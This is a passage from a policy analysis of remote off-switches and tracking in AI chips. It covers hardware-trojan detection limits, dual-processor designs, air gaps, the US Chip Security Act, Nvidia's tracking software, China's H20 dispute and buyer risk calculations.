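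Xiao and colleagues trained and tested trojan-detection programs on 16 design files based on five circuits. They measured performance with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if a program finds every trojan part and raises no false alarms. One program scored 0.914 when versions of the same circuit appeared in both training and testing. When the test circuit was absent from the training data, its score fell to 0.460, and the share of trojan parts it found fell from 85 percent to 39 percent. Another program found 55 percent but wrongly flagged 0.74 percent of harmless parts, which would mean about 7,400 false alarms in a design with a million parts. Five small circuits are too few to predict how well these programs would work on an AI chip, but the chip's design would certainly be absent from their training data.

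Designers can also try to leave a saboteur no room to add anything. *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems, Volume 2025* (2025) reports a contest on the more modern 7-nanometer generation. Four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to harden layouts against trojans, while three experts tried to insert them. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the experts could exploit.

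Ordinary testing is cheap and worth doing, but it can't prove that a chip has no hidden off-switch. Testers run the chip and check that its outputs are correct. A hidden switch does nothing until its trigger occurs, and a designer can choose a trigger so rare that testers will almost never produce it by chance.

Governments may be able to do better than these experiments suggest. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on reconstructing circuits from finished chips and found a widening gap between academic research and modern chips. They could reproduce the main results for only 7 of the 30 published sets of tools and data. They also note that the equipment costs millions of dollars, so in practice the methods are used mostly by national security agencies and those who check supply chains. A great power may therefore have methods that it keeps secret. Indonesia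 probably doesn't, and would have to trust someone else's inspection.

Because finished chips are hard to check, *Verification for International AI Governance* favors having rivals build the crucial ones together. Aarne and Petrie describe how this might work for security processors. Each bloc would keep staff and cameras in the factory, and machines might produce only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorized a change. TSMC and Nvidia would resist letting foreign inspectors watch their most valuable processes. They might accept inspection more easily for a small security processor made with older technology, but that would leave the AI chip beside it unchecked.

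### One security processor from each bloc

If two blocs can't agree on a single security processor, each could build its own to the same specification. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that contains both. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device might lock if their outputs differed. An American processor with a secret flaw could not approve a forbidden training run by itself, because the Chinese processor's output would differ. The second processor might raise the cost of the security features from about 5 percent to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

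The weakness is that either manufacturer can make the outputs differ. An American processor with a hidden trigger could start giving wrong answers on the first day of a war, and the mismatch would lock every Chinese device that contained it. A Chinese processor could do the same to American devices. Neither manufacturer would have to break the other's processor or steal a key.

Suppose each processor in a pair has an independent 5 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that its manufacturer can exploit. Cheating requires flaws in both, which has a 0.25 percent chance. Sabotage requires a flaw in at least one, which has a 9.75 percent chance, almost twice as high as with a single processor. Pairing therefore suits an agreement whose members mainly fear that others will cheat, but it is a poor choice for a country that mainly fears losing its computing.

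In *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues addressed a similar problem in devices that store cryptographic keys. They built a board with 120 security chips and divided each secret among a group of them, so that the secret stayed safe as long as one chip in the group was not compromised. They also assumed that an attacker could make compromised chips stop working. An uncompromised chip can protect the secret, but it can't do the other chips' share of the work if they stop.

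After a mismatch, the device could fall back to a baseline allowance instead of locking, so that a saboteur could interrupt large training runs but not hospitals or translation. A third processor could let the device follow the majority, but the blocs would need to find a manufacturer they both trusted. These remedies protect only against faults in the security processors. If an American company designed the AI chip that those processors control, it could have put an off-switch in that chip instead.

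Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc build the protection for the other's chips. They think this could work for the sealed enclosure that guards a chip against tampering, because each bloc would want to build one that its rival couldn't open. But they advise against letting one bloc alone build the processor that handles the other's licenses, because that bloc could put a deliberate flaw in the license mechanism and later use it to restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

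Their distinction is less clear if the enclosure can disable the chip when it detects tampering. A bloc could build an enclosure that sometimes falsely detected tampering, which would work as an off-switch. Aarne and Petrie would keep the bloc that designed the enclosure away from the finished chips, but a timer built into the enclosure would work without access. An enclosure that only records tampering would be safer to accept from a rival.

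### What an air gap can and cannot block

An owner who can't rule out a hidden switch can try to keep the trigger from reaching it. One way is an air gap, which leaves the computer with no connection to outside networks. This blocks disable commands but also cuts off the manufacturer's ordinary online services.

It does not stop a switch that works by itself, such as a circuit that counts hours of use or waits for a date. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) describes an attack that starts automatically in all the altered chips. But a timer is a poor weapon because the saboteur has to set it years in advance. It might stop the chips in the middle of a trade negotiation, or after the owner has replaced them. A government that wanted to choose the moment would need a way to send a signal.

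An air gap makes a hidden off-switch slower and less predictable to use, but not useless. An isolated cluster still needs training data, software and firmware, which somebody has to bring in on disks. The trigger could be a pattern in any of these files, and a training set collected from the internet is far too large for anyone to check by eye. A saboteur who published the pattern widely could not be sure which clusters would process it, or when, and might also disable chips in their own country.

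Owners can also make a hidden off-switch less useful by keeping a small test group of chips. Setting that group's clocks a few months ahead might reveal a switch that waits for a date. A switch that counts operating hours would show up first in the chips that have run the longest. Owners could also send new data and firmware to the test group several weeks before the main cluster. None of these measures would work against a trigger that required several conditions at once.

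Cloud companies, which have to stay online, could limit the damage from a hidden off-switch by running chips from different manufacturers and keeping some older models in service. If half a company's chips came from Nvidia and half from another designer, a switch in Nvidia's design would stop at most half of them, as long as the other half did not depend on Nvidia parts elsewhere in the data center. Writing software for both kinds of chip costs money, but the protection works even if nobody finds the switch.

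## What governments, chipmakers and buyers have chosen so far

No government has publicly ordered chipmakers to put a remote off-switch in AI chips. The US Congress is close to requiring something milder, a way to check whether exported chips have ended up in China or another restricted country. Nvidia has already started requiring some customers to use tracking software. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned whether outsiders could shut down Nvidia's chips, but a year later Beijing was letting Chinese companies buy more of them.

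### A duty to know where the chips are

The American proposal began in May 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). A House committee approved its own version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. In June, its House sponsor offered a revised text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-center AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be any reliable way to check whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern.

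Commerce could accept periodic inspections that count the chips at the buyer's site, or let an American company that keeps control of the chips attest that none are missing. It could also accept a method that times messages between the chip and a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within one millisecond, round trip, is at most 100 kilometers away. The chip can seem farther away by delaying its answer, but it cannot seem closer.

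A chip that failed the check would keep running. The exporter might have to report the failure, and officials could then investigate. Congress has therefore chosen the mildest of the possible responses to missing authorization, which is to record it.

Some supporters of tighter controls find the bill too weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, compares the March 2026 version with the original. The newer version extends the deadline for the first requirement from 180 days to a year. Commerce would have two years, instead of one, to study stronger mechanisms, and then up to two more to require them. If the bill became law this month, they might not arrive until December 2030, by which time most chips now in use would be out of service. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so a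 smuggler could borrow chips for the day of the count.

The June text is looser still. The March text required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report chips that failed the check, but under the June text the rule only "may" include it. The June text would also let Commerce waive the whole requirement if the requirement overly burdened American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. Commerce would first have to show Congress that its other powers had not solved the problem.

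The bill's prospects improved sharply in November, when many lawmakers turned against Nvidia. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding the chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Negotiators needed no further approvals after his, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026).

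Negotiators expected to release the full package, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, within days. Congress still has to pass it, as it has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The package would also stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Beijing had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

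### What the bill says about kill switches

Under the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The same clause also covers mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

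*The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill of that name, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip "without due process", which would be a narrower ban.

But the clause only means that Congress is not ordering the Commerce Department to require a kill switch. It doesn't forbid Commerce to require one under another law or stop Nvidia from building one. The next lines of the bill preserve all of Commerce's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the main law on sensitive exports. Commerce can attach conditions to the export licenses it grants. A future administration could argue that requiring the chips to have an expiring operating license was one such condition, and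 a court would have to decide whether that was lawful.

Other parts of the bill matter more to a wary buyer than its best-known clause. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions or buyers, but could not use the bill to impose them on chips inside the United States. American companies would therefore not share any risk the mechanisms brought, and a buyer could no longer rely on the protection of using exactly the same product as the manufacturer's own government.

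The bill would also let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. The record would clearly help against smuggling, but a government planning sabotage could also use it to choose which chips to target. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would hold the location data and notify officials only of evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text doesn't guarantee this, since Commerce could demand whatever information it needed for the record.

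### From tracking to operating licenses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes an earlier version of the bill, under which Commerce would have assessed further mechanisms, including ones that would slow a chip or act as a kill switch. It also warns that even the tracking mechanism could create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit. The June 2026 text dropped the reference to kill switches from the study, but would still have Commerce examine any appropriate method of preventing "unauthorized use". That could include an expiring license, although the clause on functionality would make it hard to impose one under this bill alone.

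In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters he would propose rules to track chips and keep them from booting without a proper license (Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). He then cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which covers only tracking. In November 2026, he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU.

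The argument for going beyond tracking is that tracking can't stop a chip from working once it has reached China, whereas an expiring license could. Some supporters would require licenses only for exports with a high risk of diversion. That would spare most allied buyers, but it would give the license authority power over the countries that have the most reason to fear it.

Buyers could also be offered access to chips in exchange for accepting licensing. Under the June text, Commerce would assess whether chips with security mechanisms could go to more countries than current rules allow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar case for tracking, arguing that countries now shut out because of smuggling could buy American chips if someone could verify where the chips were. A buyer whose only alternative is no chip may well accept a tracked one, but would give up much more by accepting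 a licensed chip if that were the later offer.

### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had been far more confident. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes the interview, he recalled them saying in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in the story.

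His account is still plausible, because Nvidia has said something similar in public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and adds that prototypes already run on H100 chips. The trade groups' better argument is that a prototype on a few servers doesn't show how often, at scale, slow networks would cause chips that are where they should be to fail the check. If 0.1 percent of a million exported chips failed each day, investigators would have 1,000 cases a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

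Trade groups have also objected that many data centers are isolated from outside networks. The bill addresses this fairly well, because isolated sites could use inspections instead.

Nvidia has meanwhile built much of what the bill calls for. In December 2025, Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) reported that the company's new monitoring service could show customers where their GPUs were. In May 2026, Nvidia made the optional service, called Fleet Intelligence, free to owners of its three latest generations of data-center GPU (Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026)).

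On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States will have to use software that can track processors for US government audits, Faisal reports. The announcement came days before Huang was due to testify to Congress (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

The software, as Nvidia described it in 2025, only reads data from GPUs, so the requirement doesn't give Nvidia a kill switch. But many foreign neoclouds will now have to keep an Nvidia program installed, and a later version could send disable commands to any GPU whose firmware obeyed them. Buyers have reason to watch for any update that lets the software write to GPUs.

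### The dispute over the H20

The US government blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China, in April 2025 and agreed in July to let them resume. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and back doors in the H20 and to hand over supporting documents.

The regulator's public notice gave two reasons for suspicion. American lawmakers had called for advanced chips to include tracking functions, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The notice included no test results and didn't describe a specific flaw.

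Both grounds concern what someone could build. The lawmakers' bill had not passed, and would not have applied to chips already sold. The remark about mature technology resembles what Foster and independent experts had told Reuters two months earlier, that much of the technology for tracking was already in Nvidia's chips. They were describing the chips' existing security features, which isn't evidence that anyone had turned those features into an off-switch.

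Nvidia denied the charge at once, and in August published a longer statement that its GPUs have no kill switches, back doors or spyware. No current method can rule out a hidden switch across an entire AI chip, so Nvidia could not prove its claim. China could have proved its case by showing a single chip with such a switch, and Chinese laboratories had plenty of H20s to take apart. If they had found a switch, Beijing would have had a strong motive to publish it, though it might have kept quiet in order to study it.

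The timing suggests Beijing had motives besides security. The summons came about two weeks after Washington agreed to reopen sales, while the two governments were negotiating over trade and Beijing was promoting Chinese chips. A security warning helped Beijing with both, whether or not its officials believed it. They may well have, since American proposals for remote shutdown gave them good reason to wonder how far the work had gone.

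### Nvidia's argument and the Clipper Chip

NVIDIA bases its case against kill switches partly on the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government announced in 1993 as a way to protect telephone calls from eavesdroppers while letting the police listen with legal authorization. Two federal agencies each held half of the key to every chip, so neither could unlock a call alone.

To let the police listen, each chip had to send a block of data that identified it and contained an encrypted copy of the call's key. The receiving chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the data. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze pointed out that a 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could generate random blocks until one passed and send it in place of the real one. The call would still be strongly encrypted, but the police could not decrypt it.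 The government abandoned the program within a few years.

The Clipper Chip left honest users exposed to anyone who stole or misused the keys, while a criminal with some skill could evade government eavesdropping. This should worry supporters of a kill switch in AI chips, which could fail in the same way if a smuggler used a firmware flaw to bypass it and law-abiding owners did not. Dividing the Clipper keys between two agencies didn't protect foreign customers, since both agencies answered to the same government.

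NVIDIA adds that governments have until now pushed companies to remove weaknesses, whereas a mandatory kill switch would force manufacturers to add one and defend it for the life of the chip. For example, officials and manufacturers worked together to repair Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that let programs steal data from ordinary processors. The company compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

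This is a strong argument against a disable command, but it proves less than Nvidia suggests. Nvidia's firmware signing key is already a single point of failure, and customers' main protection is that they can decline updates. Some of Nvidia's examples also don't apply, because the current proposals don't cover the chips in game consoles or most hospital scanners.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location checks are nothing like the Clipper Chip because they need only a software update, can't read what a chip is computing, and would use software that is open to inspection and under the owner's control. In support, it cites Nvidia's own statement that optional software controlled by the user is not a back door.

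The reply is right about secrecy. A published function is not a back door in the usual sense, and an owner who can read the code can check that it only reports a location. But once the law or a sales contract requires the software, the owner can no longer turn it off without consequences, even if the owner runs it. Owners lose little control to location checks, because the chip keeps working. An operating license could let a foreign government stop the chip even if all its code were published.

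### Allies that depend on American chips

Concern about American control over technology extends beyond China. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, whom the United States had sanctioned, had lost a Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court. The case still alarmed European officials, because it involved an ordinary commercial service and a government they regarded as an ally.

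European buyers worried about a remote shutdown have few alternatives for AI chips, because all of the largest designers except Huawei are American. A German company that replaced its Nvidia chips with Huawei's would depend on China instead of the United States. Buying from both countries would limit the loss from any one shutdown, but most European governments would probably not want Chinese hardware in sensitive systems.

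Europe does have power over the machines that make the chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its equipment at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The purpose was to stop whoever seized the machines from using them, as with the lock on the stolen harvesters. If the report is right, important chipmaking machines already have the kind of remote off switch that Nvidia says should never be built into chips.

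The defense bill also includes the MATCH Act, which would make ASML and similar companies ask the US government for permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier draft would have banned such servicing. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules with the Act. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, so refusing permission would gradually weaken equipment that Chinese factories had already bought. Withholding a chip license would similarly disable hardware its buyer already owned, but the chip would stop on a known date, while a machine might last for months.

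### Whether fear has changed what buyers purchase

Commercial buyers have a good reason to keep buying chips that somebody might one day switch off. Suppose a foreign chip does twice as much work as a domestic one for the same price, and both last three years. At the start of each year there is a chance p that a foreign government will stop the foreign chip for good. The amount of work its owner can expect, measured in years of full use, is

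(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³

The domestic chip, at half the speed, does the equivalent of 1.5 years of the foreign chip's work. The two are equal when p, the yearly chance of a shutdown, is about 31 percent. A company that only wants the most computing for its money should therefore choose the foreign chip unless it thinks the chance is higher than that.

An army would reason differently, because it needs its chips most during a war, when a shutdown is most likely. A low average loss over three years would not help it if all the losses came in the same week. Fear of a shutdown should therefore affect government and military purchases long before it affects a country's total imports.

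China's behavior since the H20 dispute roughly fits that pattern. In August 2025 officials discouraged companies from using the H20, particularly for government work, and in November sources told Reuters that new state-funded data centers would have to use Chinese AI chips. Private companies still wanted Nvidia's products. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how Washington reopened a path for sales of the more powerful H200 in January 2026. ByteDance and Tencent took their first deliveries in August 2026 with Beijing's permission.

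But industrial policy could also explain the pattern. A government that wants more customers for Chinese chipmakers can most easily start with the data centers it pays for, and would let private companies buy foreign chips only where domestic ones fall short. The seven months between Washington's change of policy and the first deliveries could reflect security reviews, support for Huawei, bargaining with the United States, or all of these.

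Total sales are even less useful for judging whether Chinese customers have become more afraid of remote disablement. Nvidia's $2.4 billion quarter in China came more than a year after the regulator's warning, so the warning had not ended demand. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, but that drop followed its own decision to stop selling there, as Congress prepared further limits. Price doesn't explain the drop either, because Nvidia was not offering the chips at any price.

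Better evidence of buyers' preferences may soon be available. If the Chip Security Act passes, chips exported before its rules take effect will have no mandatory tracking, while later chips of the same model may have it. A higher second-hand price for the earlier chips would show that buyers will pay to avoid tracking. Smugglers would also push up that price, so researchers would have to look at places where smuggling is rare. Neoclouds outside the United States could provide an earlier hint if they start buying from AMD or Huawei because of Nvidia's new software requirement.

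### Whether a legal ban would reassure a buyer

Even if Congress went further than the current bill and banned kill switches in exported chips outright, a foreign government would still have to consider how long the ban would last. Congress could repeal it within days if a war began. A president might not wait for Congress, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives presidents broad control over dealings with foreign countries once they declare a national emergency. It is unclear whether that power would extend to ordering Nvidia to disable chips it had already sold, and a court might take months to decide.

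How well the ban protects buyers depends on whether it covers building the switch or only using it. If the chips already contain a licensing mechanism and the law only forbids the government to misuse it, a change in the law takes effect as soon as officials stop signing licenses, and buyers lose their protection when they need it.

If a ban on building off-switches into chips were repealed, chips that had shipped without one would still lack it, and new circuits could not be added to them. Ansari's estimate that companies would need 18 months to 4 years just to develop on-chip controls gives a rough idea of how long the hardware protection would last. Firmware can be changed faster. Petrie thought engineers could produce a sturdy version of firmware licensing in six months, and a government could have it written secretly in advance. Buyers could then protect themselves only by refusing the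 update.

A ban could also help in peacetime. Nvidia's lawyers could cite it to resist an informal request from the White House, and an engineer told to add a switch would know the order was illegal. The limits on Starshield suggest that such pressure is more likely than a total shutdown. A ban would do less to protect a country that expects to fight the United States, and it would not protect against a switch that an intelligence agency had hidden without the manufacturer's knowledge.

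Buyers also have to judge where American policy is heading. In about a year and a half, the Chip Security Act went from calling for officials to study kill switches to disclaiming any order to require them, and one of its cosponsors already plans a bill that would require operating licenses. An AI chip bought today should last about three years, so Congress could change direction again while it is in use.
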